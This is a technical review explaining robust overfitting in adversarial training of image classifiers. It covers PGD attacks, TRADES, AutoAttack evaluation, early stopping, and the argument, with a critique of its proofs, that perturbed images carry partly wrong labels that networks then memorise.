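# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: the role of label noise and soft labels

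## Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a failure that can occur when training image classifiers to withstand deliberate tampering. After some point in training, the network keeps improving on the tampered images it trains on but gets worse on tampered images it has never seen. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect and showed how widespread it is. It has no full remedy yet. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

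### Adversarial examples and how networks train on them

An image classifier assigns an image a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, which is large when the labelled class gets a low probability. An attacker can instead change the image's pixels to raise the loss, and changes that a person would hardly notice can raise it so far that the classifier picks the wrong class. An image changed in this way, within a fixed limit, is an adversarial example.

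The perturbation radius, ε, limits how much the attacker can change an image. Most of the work here uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8. This is an ℓ∞ limit. Some experiments instead use an ℓ2 limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change and lets single pixels change more.

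Searching every permitted change is hopeless, so attacks follow the gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the label and α for the step size. The projection Π moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Rice and colleagues start from a random point and take ten steps of 2/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range.

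Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard choice. For a handful of images they ran it from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also wrote down the objective that now defines adversarial training:

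$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. For each small batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network and updates the parameters on the resulting adversarial examples. The label y stays the same however δ changes the image. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that keeping the label fixed makes it partly wrong.

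Such a network has two scores. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. They tend to pull against each other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the tension explicit by splitting the robust error in two: images the network gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part. In its usual form it minimises

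$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where f(x) is the network's predicted distribution. CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction drifts when the image changes, and it makes no use of the label. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets the exchange rate. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

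### Why AutoAttack is the preferred measure

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack such as PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack therefore makes a network look safer than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to search in. A defence can cause this by multiplying the network's raw outputs by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions and makes it no more robust.

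AutoAttack, their replacement, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides the correct class's lead over a rival class by a difference between outputs, so scaling all the outputs by the same factor doesn't change it. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

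Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than ten points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight. One defence kept 89.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0% against the same attack with a different loss. Three adversarially trained models lost much less. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%, and an early-stopped model from Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.4%. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for its defences, which numbered more than 120 according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the common basis for comparison.

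### The decline that Rice and colleagues measured

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can, because longer training rarely lowers test accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, continuing past a certain point does lower robust test accuracy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they continued training robust models that had already been released. They saved copies of each network at intervals, called checkpoints, and tested them with PGD. The overfitting gap is the robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus that at the last one, in percentage points.

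| Dataset (ℓ∞ radius) | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Overfitting gap | Standard accuracy at best robust checkpoint | Standard accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (8/255) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% |

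The "last" figures are averages over the final five epochs (passes through the training set). Robust accuracy on ImageNet varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch, so its gap is approximate. Under ℓ2 limits, the gap ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. The robust accuracies in the table are probably a few points too high because they were measured with PGD, but each row compares checkpoints under the same attack.

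On CIFAR-10, the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. Robust test accuracy jumped right after the first drop, peaked shortly afterwards and then declined, while robust training accuracy kept rising. Schedules that lowered the learning rate more gradually also led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust test accuracy began to decline before the first drop. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than lowering it suddenly.

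Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained the same kind of network at seven perturbation radii from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at the radius used to train it. They saw no robust overfitting at small radii, but it dominated at large ones.

Robust overfitting also occurred with other training methods. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of TRADES fell from 55.0% to 49.4%, and training with the one-step FGSM attack showed a gap of 6.1 points. (FGSM training can also suffer "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist only the weak attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals this failure, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images.) The problem persists with newer architectures. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues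 (2025) compared 229 models, including transformers, and found that adversarial training still improves robustness at the expense of lower standard accuracy and a wider gap between training and test performance.

### Early stopping and its price

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint and discarding the rest. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains over plain adversarial training. With the same architecture and a 20-step PGD attack, early-stopped plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score biases the result upward, but a validation set avoids this with almost no loss of accuracy. When Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint on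 those, a smaller network reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

They then tried the classic regularisers, methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Penalties on large parameters ended training at 44.8% (ℓ2, also called weight decay) and 47.0% (ℓ1). Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, ended at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 50.9%. All of these fell short of the 53.1% reached by early stopping. Settings strong enough to remove the decline also kept the network from learning what it should. Combining the methods with early stopping did not help much, as the best checkpoints under weight decay, cutout and mixup lay between 53.3% and 53.7%. Only extra unlabelled images, added to the training set with machine-made labels, brought a clear gain when combined with early stopping.

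Early stopping at the robust peak gives up between 0.2 and 1.4 points of standard accuracy on the three smaller datasets (last columns of the table), where standard accuracy was still rising slowly while robust accuracy fell. Dong and colleagues note that the best checkpoints for the two measures often do not coincide. The loss is modest, and the more serious objection is that early stopping does not address the cause of robust overfitting. It ends training when further fitting becomes harmful, without explaining why this happens.

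### Labels, memorisation and double descent

One family of explanations looks at the labels. In ordinary training each image carries a hard label, which puts all probability on one class: 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other nine. A soft label spreads it, say 0.8 on "cat", 0.15 on "dog" and the rest in crumbs. The choice changes what the loss asks for. If q is the label and p the network's prediction, the cross-entropy is

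$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, the loss reduces to −log p for the labelled class and reaches zero only when the network assigns that class a probability of 1. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at p = q, so the network can minimise it without assigning any class a probability of 1.

Labels can also be wrong. The true label distribution is the probability of each class given the image, and usually nobody knows it; the assigned label is whatever the training set contains. Dong and colleagues define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one:

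$$p_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\tilde{y}_i \neq y_i)$$

where ỹ is the assigned label, y the true one and N the number of examples. In the ordinary case the noise comes from annotators, one of whom tagged a cat as a dog.

A network can fit that mislabelled cat, but only through details peculiar to that picture, such as a patch of carpet in the corner. This is memorisation, and it does not help on new images. Modern networks can fit a training set perfectly even when all its labels are random and there is no pattern to learn, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recalls. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training fits its hardest examples only by memorising them.

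Label noise also affects how test error changes during training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, and a similar curve appears as network size increases. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Deep double descent*, places the peak in test error where a network can only just fit its training set.

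Double descent depends heavily on label noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* reports that the double descent peak grows with the share of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no epoch-wise double descent at any network width when fewer than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong, and a strong effect in wide networks at 10%. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows the effect at 20% noise, again only in networks above a certain width.

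Researchers disagree about whether robust overfitting is part of double descent. Rice and colleagues treated the two as separate phenomena because wider networks ended up more robust, while longer training reduced robustness at every width. However, they trained for only 200 epochs. Dong and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far longer. In a relatively large network, the robust test error rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it only rose, and in a small one it fell throughout. Standard training on images with noisy labels produces much the same patterns, but Dong and colleagues had not added any label noise.

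## Why a perturbed image may no longer fit its original label

Dong and colleagues added no wrong labels in the long training runs just described, so if label noise explains their curves, adversarial training must create it. They trace the noise to the practice of giving each perturbed image the label of the original. PGD may change a photograph of a cat so that it looks a little more like a dog, but the changed photograph keeps the label "cat" with probability 1. They try to prove that this practice makes some labels wrong and to put a lower bound on how many.

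### True labels and assigned labels

The theory treats the true label Y of an image x as a random draw from a distribution P(Y|x). One can picture this distribution as the answers thousands of careful people would give when shown the image. If 90% answer "cat" and 10% "dog", P(Y|x) gives those classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The assigned label Ỹ is also a random draw, made by the image's annotator. For clean images, Dong and colleagues assume that annotators make no errors, so P(Ỹ|x) = P(Y|x).

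An attack turns x into x′, whose true label Y′ follows a new distribution, P(Y′|x′). The assigned label still comes from the old one. The label mismatch is therefore the distance between P(Y|x) and P(Y′|x′), which Dong and colleagues measure by total variation:

$$\|P(Y|x)-P(Y'|x')\|_{TV}=\frac12\sum_j\big|P(Y=j|x)-P(Y'=j|x')\big|$$

This distance runs from 0 to 1. It equals the amount of probability that must move between classes to turn one distribution into the other, so going from 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog to 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog gives a distance of 0.2.

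The theory also uses a measure of how clear the clean images are, called data quality, q. It is the average probability that the true distribution assigns to an image's recorded label. (This q is a single number, unrelated to the soft label q in the cross-entropy formula.) A training set of unmistakable photographs has q = 1. At q = 0.9, a new label drawn from the true distribution would match the recorded one 90% of the time.

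### How far an attack moves the true distribution

Dong and colleagues start with an ideal case in which the attacker knows the true distribution and attacks it directly. Write P_y(x) for the true probability of the labelled class. The attacker takes one step of length ε in the direction that lowers P_y fastest:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla P_y(x)}{\|\nabla P_y(x)\|}$$

They call this FGSM, although it follows the gradient itself and not its sign. Their Lemma 4.1 gives a lower limit on the resulting mismatch:

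$$\|P(Y|x)-P(Y'|x')\|_{TV}\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big(1-P_y(x)\big)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

L bounds how fast P_y can change per unit of distance. The other two constants, σ_m and σ_M, describe curvature. They are the smallest and largest eigenvalues, anywhere within the perturbation radius, of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of P_y.

The proof begins by noting that the mismatch is at least half of what the labelled class loses. (It is in fact at least the whole loss, since other classes must gain whatever this one gives up, so the lemma is weaker than it could be by a factor of two.) A second-order expansion then shows that the loss is at least

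$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla P_y(x)\|-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sigma_M$$

which is slope times distance, less an allowance for the slope levelling off.

It remains to show that the slope at x is not zero. Dong and colleagues use x\*, the nearest image whose label is certain (P_y = 1). No probability can exceed 1, so P_y is at its maximum at x\* and the slope there is zero. P_y changes by at most L per unit of distance, so x\* is at least (1 − P_y(x))/L away from x. Moving from x\* to x, the slope grows by at least σ_m per unit of distance, so at x it is at least σ_m(1 − P_y(x))/L. Substituting this bound into the expansion gives the lemma.

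### From mismatch to wrong labels

A mismatch between distributions implies a minimum number of wrong labels. Suppose annotators would write "cat" for 90% of a group of similar images, while the true label is "cat" for only 70%. However one pairs the written labels with the true ones, at least 20% of the pairs must disagree. This is the content of Lemma 4.2, which adds a correction for the finite size N of the training set. With probability 1 − γ,

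$$p_e\ge\bar m-s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

where p_e is the share of wrong labels and m̄ is the distance between the assigned and true distributions, averaged over the images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the correction s is only 0.6 percentage points.

Applying this to the perturbed training set and averaging the first lemma over all images yields the main result, Theorem 4.3:

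$$p_e\ge\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m(1-q)}{2L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma_M}{4}-s$$

Only the first term is positive. It grows with the perturbation radius and with 1 − q, the average doubt about the clean labels. Dong and colleagues think this explains why robust overfitting fades at small radii and on clearer images, and they tested both effects in training experiments. The dependence on radius is well supported. Yu and colleagues also observed it in experiments, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports milder overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than at larger radii.

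The formula supports that reading only over a limited range. Ignoring the sampling correction, the right-hand side peaks at ε = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M) and turns negative at twice that radius. Even where the lower bound rises, this doesn't prove that the quantity it bounds rises too.

### A worked example with ten classes

Dong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a training subset in which every image is the same and its label is certain. An attack then takes a share η of the probability away from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over the others. With ten classes and η = 0.1, the labelled class keeps 0.9 and each of the other nine gets 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The mismatch is

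$$\tfrac12\Big(0.1+9\times\tfrac{0.1}{9}\Big)=0.1$$

so at least 10% of the labels are wrong, apart from sampling error. In a set of 1,000 such images labelled "cat", true labels drawn afresh would come out as about 900 cats and 11 of each other class, while the training set contains 1,000 cats. If an attack did this to every image in CIFAR-10, 5,000 of its 50,000 training labels would count as wrong, although no image had changed much.

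In this example, all 1,000 copies carry the same label, so a network could fit them with a single rule. It would be overconfident, but it wouldn't need to memorise anything. With ordinary label noise, an annotator might mislabel one cat in a hundred, and that label would conflict with the other ninety-nine. Dong and colleagues remark that real data has images with similar features instead of identical copies. Similar images can have conflicting labels, because a cat pushed towards "dog" and a dog pushed towards "cat" may end up looking alike but keep their original labels.

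### From the ideal attacker to a trained network

A real attacker follows the gradient of a network, since nobody has access to the true distribution. For an ordinary network, an attack that changes the prediction usually doesn't change the true label. To apply the argument to real attacks, Dong and colleagues have to show that an adversarially trained network's predictions are close to the true distribution.

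Their Lemma 4.4 groups the training images into balls of radius ρε, where ρ is at least 1. Within a ball the true distribution can't vary much, because L limits its slope, so the average of the hard labels in the ball is a fair estimate of it. A network whose own slope stays below L_θ can't fit each of those labels separately, and the loss is lowest when it predicts something near their average. For most images near the training set, with probability 1 − γ,

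$$\|f_\theta(x)-P(Y|x)\|_{TV}\le s\sqrt{\kappa K N_{\rho\varepsilon}}+\rho\varepsilon\Big(L+\big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\big)L_\theta\Big)$$

Here f_θ is the network's predicted distribution, s is the sampling correction from Lemma 4.2, K is the number of classes and N_ρε is the number of balls. The constant κ sets the share of images the guarantee covers, which is slightly more than half at κ = 2.

Reducing the first term increases the second. For the first term to be at most 0.1 on CIFAR-10, at 95% confidence and κ = 2, all 50,000 photographs must fit in at most thirteen balls. Balls of radius 8/255 are too small, because two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 16/255 in some colour value. The balls must be far larger, and the second term grows in proportion to their radius. The guarantee is therefore useful only if both the network and the true distribution are extremely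 flat.

Theorem 4.5 combines the pieces. The true distribution must shift by at least as much as the network's prediction does, less the approximation error at x and again at x′:

$$p_e\ge\varepsilon\Big[\frac{\sigma_m}{2L_\theta}\big(1-\mathbb{E}_x f_\theta(x)_y\big)-2\rho\Big(L+\big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\big)L_\theta\Big)\Big]-\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma_M}{4}-\xi s$$

with ξ = 1 + √(4κN_ρεK), and with σ_m and σ_M now describing the curvature of the network's prediction.

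Dong and colleagues concede that the approximation may be poor if training does not regularise the network carefully. There is also direct evidence that robustness does not make a network a good stand-in for human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each image showed. Seventeen other robust models matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 81.3% for people matching one another. The four models used to make the images did no better than chance on those designed to make them disagree with another model. These images are far from small perturbations of photographs, and Reznik and colleagues chose them to be hard. But an attack also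 searches for images on which a network goes wrong, and Theorem 4.5 depends on the network's predictions being right for those images.

### Testing the bound

If every clean label is certain (q = 1), the positive term in Theorem 4.3 vanishes and the right-hand side is negative. The theorem then gives no information, because a share of wrong labels can't be negative anyway. In practice, q is close to 1 for CIFAR-10, since most of its photographs show one obvious object. The worked example also starts with a certain label on every clean image, so its shift of η is an assumption and does not follow from the theorem.

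The lemma's curvature condition also contradicts its proof. The lemma requires σ_m, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, to be positive throughout the perturbation radius, which would make P_y curve upwards in every direction, like a bowl. But the proof relies on the maximum x\*, and no eigenvalue can be positive at a maximum. If P_y curved upwards all the way from x to x\*, where the slope is zero, x\* would be a low point of that path.

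Reading σ_m and σ_M as singular values, which for a Hessian are the eigenvalues without their signs, removes the contradiction, and every inequality in the proof then makes sense. It also changes the result. Suppose x\* lies within the perturbation radius and all singular values there are at least σ_m. If the Hessian varies continuously, no eigenvalue can change sign without passing through zero, so all of them are negative throughout, as they are at x\*. P_y is then shaped like a dome. On a dome, the slope gets steeper as the attacker moves away from the top, so curvature adds to the loss of probability:

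$$\|P(Y|x)-P(Y'|x')\|_{TV}\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(1-P_y(x)\big)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_m$$

This repaired bound is stronger than the published one and stays positive when the clean label is certain, but it makes the demanding assumption that the dome falls away in all 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). For a perfectly clear picture of a cat, even slightly darkening one pixel in the corner of the background would have to make "cat" less probable. If a single direction leaves the label distribution unchanged, σ_m is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

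For a trained network, the smallest singular value, σ_m, is zero by construction. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains that the raw class scores of such a network are linear functions of the input around almost any image. All curvature comes from the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image therefore has a rank no greater than the number of classes. The same reasoning applies to the probability of a single class, so on CIFAR-10 that probability can curve in at most ten of the 3,072 input directions. Because σ_m is zero, the only positive term in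 Theorem 4.5 is also zero.

The published bound has another problem when the limit applies to each colour value separately, as it does in most experiments. The appendix multiplies the subtracted term by √d for this case, because the Euclidean length of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its largest entry. But the subtracted term contains the squared length of the perturbation, so the factor should be d. For example, the ordinary FGSM step changes each of the 3,072 values by ε = 8/255, so its squared length is exactly dε², or about 3.02.

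| Factor | Value on CIFAR-10 | Subtracted term at ε = 8/255 | Distance from x to x\* needed for a positive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d, as printed | 55.4 | 0.014 σ_M | more than 0.87 |
| d, as corrected | 3,072 | 0.76 σ_M | more than 48 |

The last column follows from the lemma's constants. The bound is positive only if (1 − P_y(x))/L exceeds half of ε times the factor. Since (1 − P_y(x))/L can't be larger than the distance to x\*, x\* must be farther away than half of ε times the factor. A permitted perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. With the printed factor, the bound can be positive while x\* is within that reach, but with the correct factor x\* would have to be at least 48 away, when the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 55.4. The proof would then depend on curvature far outside the region where it makes assumptions about curvature. The dome version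 subtracts nothing, so the factor doesn't matter there.

Perturbed images may still carry slightly wrong labels. This only requires the attack to find some direction in which the true label distribution changes. The theorems do not prove that this happens on real images, and they give no usable estimate of the size of the change.

### The same mismatch without curvature

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, identified the mismatch with a simpler argument. The usual robust error compares the network's prediction at x′ with the true distribution at x, so even a network that reproduced the true distribution everywhere would have a positive error. They argue for comparing the prediction with the true distribution at x′ instead, and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE.

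For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the two errors are tied together:

$$\big|R_{\text{usual}}-C\big|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C$$

The constant C is the average, over images, of the furthest the true distribution moves within the perturbation radius. While the usual error is large, reducing it also lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the usual error drops below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound on SCORE. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem with two classes and a single input number, where they could compute C to be about 0.12. During training, SCORE fell at first, then began to rise when the usual error reached roughly 0.12, even though the usual error was still falling.

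The argument requires only that C be above zero, and doesn't depend on a Hessian or on a nearby image whose label is certain. Nobody can compute C exactly on real images, though, and Pang and colleagues do not present their account of overfitting as conclusive. Rice and colleagues also measured a decline in robust test accuracy, which is different from a rise in SCORE. Robust test accuracy is itself measured against the copied labels of perturbed test images, so a network that learned a consistent rule for copied labels would keep scoring well. For test accuracy to fall, the mismatch has to behave like noise and lead the network to memorise.

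### A shifted distribution and a changed answer

In this theory, a label can be partly wrong even when everyone would still give the image the same label. If a perturbation lowers the true probability of "cat" from 1 to 0.9, a person asked for one answer still chooses "cat", and so does the best possible classifier. The hard label is wrong only because it assigns "cat" a probability of 1 instead of 0.9.

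Such a shift need not do harm if data are plentiful. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that with unlimited data, standard and adversarial training produce the same classifier as long as the attack can't change which class is most likely, even if it changes the probabilities. Pang and colleagues find a conflict because they compare whole distributions, not just the top class. Any damage from a mild mismatch must therefore come from training on a limited number of images.

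Evidence that people change their answers when an image is perturbed would show that the true label distribution changes a lot on at least some images, which is more than the theory requires.

### What people see in perturbed images

Researchers usually assume that a perturbation of 8/255 does not change how people see an image. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) say that such perturbations are imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and do not change the label a person would give. In their view, some images begin to look partly like another class at 16/255, such as a frog that resembles a deer, and at 32/255 the label often changes. They support this with example images and did not run a labelling study.

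Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how accurately people label attacked images. They trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, then collected the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which it failed. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and then the clean version, marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The three people were on average about 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each lost at least 21 points.

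Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, 28% of those that fooled the network and 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, which means the attack had turned them into recognisable pictures of another class. The others had become too unclear to identify. Assuming people would correctly label the 7,371 images that did not fool the network, their accuracy on the full attacked test set is about 90%.

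These figures allow a rough estimate of the mismatch in the theory. The mismatch on an image is at least as large as the fall in the probability of its original class. If human answers approximate the true distribution, that fall averages 25 points on the 2,629 images. Counting it as zero on the other images gives an average mismatch of at least 0.066 over the test set. This is equivalent to 6.6% wrong labels, the same order of magnitude as the 10% in the worked example. The estimate rests on three raters who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study, and it could be too low if the attack also blurred some of the images that the network got right.

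How much a perturbation affects people depends on the network used to compute it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed online workers perturbed ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. Small perturbations computed on a standard network hardly affected the answers, but perturbations of the same size computed on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them at a Euclidean length of 30. That is well above the usual limit, since a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a length of about 12 at that image size. The difference between the networks still fits the label-noise account, because a network becomes more robust during adversarial training, so attacks computed on it may shift the true labels more later in training.

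Two other observations support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience shown CIFAR-100 images attacked within 8/255 mostly mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attack intended. The audience chose from a short list of classes, and the note gives no counts. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes altering MNIST handwritten digits to change what people see without changing a network's prediction. When the number of altered pixels was limited, at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 digits.

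All these studies used images made to test networks or people, but the label-noise explanation is about the images a network trains on. Training attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and the networks in most robust overfitting experiments are less robust than the one Bartoldson and colleagues built. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the usual ten-step PGD training attack to one picture of a horse, and the result could pass for a horse, a dog or a blend of the two, but they did not count how often this happens.

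## How mismatched labels lead to overfitting

Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of their label-noise paper, infer that slightly wrong labels lead to overfitting in the same way as wrong labels do in ordinary training. The network first learns patterns that many images share, and robust accuracy rises on both training and test images. The harm comes later, when it memorises the labels that those patterns can't account for. What it memorises depends on which images happen to be in the training set, so its predictions on new images become more erratic and robust test accuracy falls.

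### From shared patterns to memorised labels

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why a network goes on to memorise. If z_k is the network's raw output for class k, p_k the predicted probability and q_k the label's probability, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\Big(-\sum_j q_j\log p_j\Big)=p_k-q_k$$

Training on an image therefore keeps pushing the outputs until the prediction equals the label. For example, 100 attacked pictures might look much alike, with 90 labelled "cat" and ten labelled "dog". Such a mixture can arise when attacks make pictures of cats and dogs more alike. A network that uses only what the pictures have in common must give them all the same prediction. When it predicts "cat" with probability 0.9, each of the 90 cat labels pushes the cat output up by 0.1 and each of the ten dog labels pushes it down by 0.9. These pushes cancel, so the network learns nothing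 more from the shared pattern.

When the network gives each of the 100 pictures a 0.9 probability of being a cat, the average loss is still about 0.33. The network can reduce it to zero only by using details specific to each picture to separate the ten labelled "dog" from the 90 labelled "cat". On new pictures of the same kind, 0.9 was already the best possible prediction, so moving closer to certainty makes the predictions worse.

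### Training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues, a separate team from Chengyu Dong's, tested how much a network can memorise during adversarial training. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, leaving no shared pattern to learn. Memorising is harder in adversarial training than in ordinary training because the network must give an image the same label under every permitted change, which takes a far more complicated decision boundary.

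They trained a large network (WRN-28-10, a "wide residual network") in two ways, with ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255. One was PGD-AT, which is plain adversarial training with PGD. The other was TRADES, with its weight β set to 6. On true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on clean and attacked training images. On random labels, PGD-AT never got going, but TRADES again came close to 100%. These are the results for TRADES without regularisers:

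| Labels | Training images, clean | Training images, attacked | Test images, clean | Test images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |

A network trained on random labels classifies clean test images at chance level for ten classes, and the attack reduces its accuracy to nearly zero. The same contrast between the two methods appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with other architectures and under an ℓ2 limit, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. Regularisers hindered memorisation but did not prevent it. With various combinations of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, TRADES still fitted at least 69.6% of the attacked training images with random labels.

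The failure of PGD-AT looks at first like a lack of capacity, but larger networks failed too. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trace it to unstable gradients. Let J be the adversarial loss on one image and L the loss on its clean version. If a permitted change to the image can alter the parameter gradient of L by at most εK, then for any two settings of the parameters

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2\le\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|_2+2\varepsilon K$$

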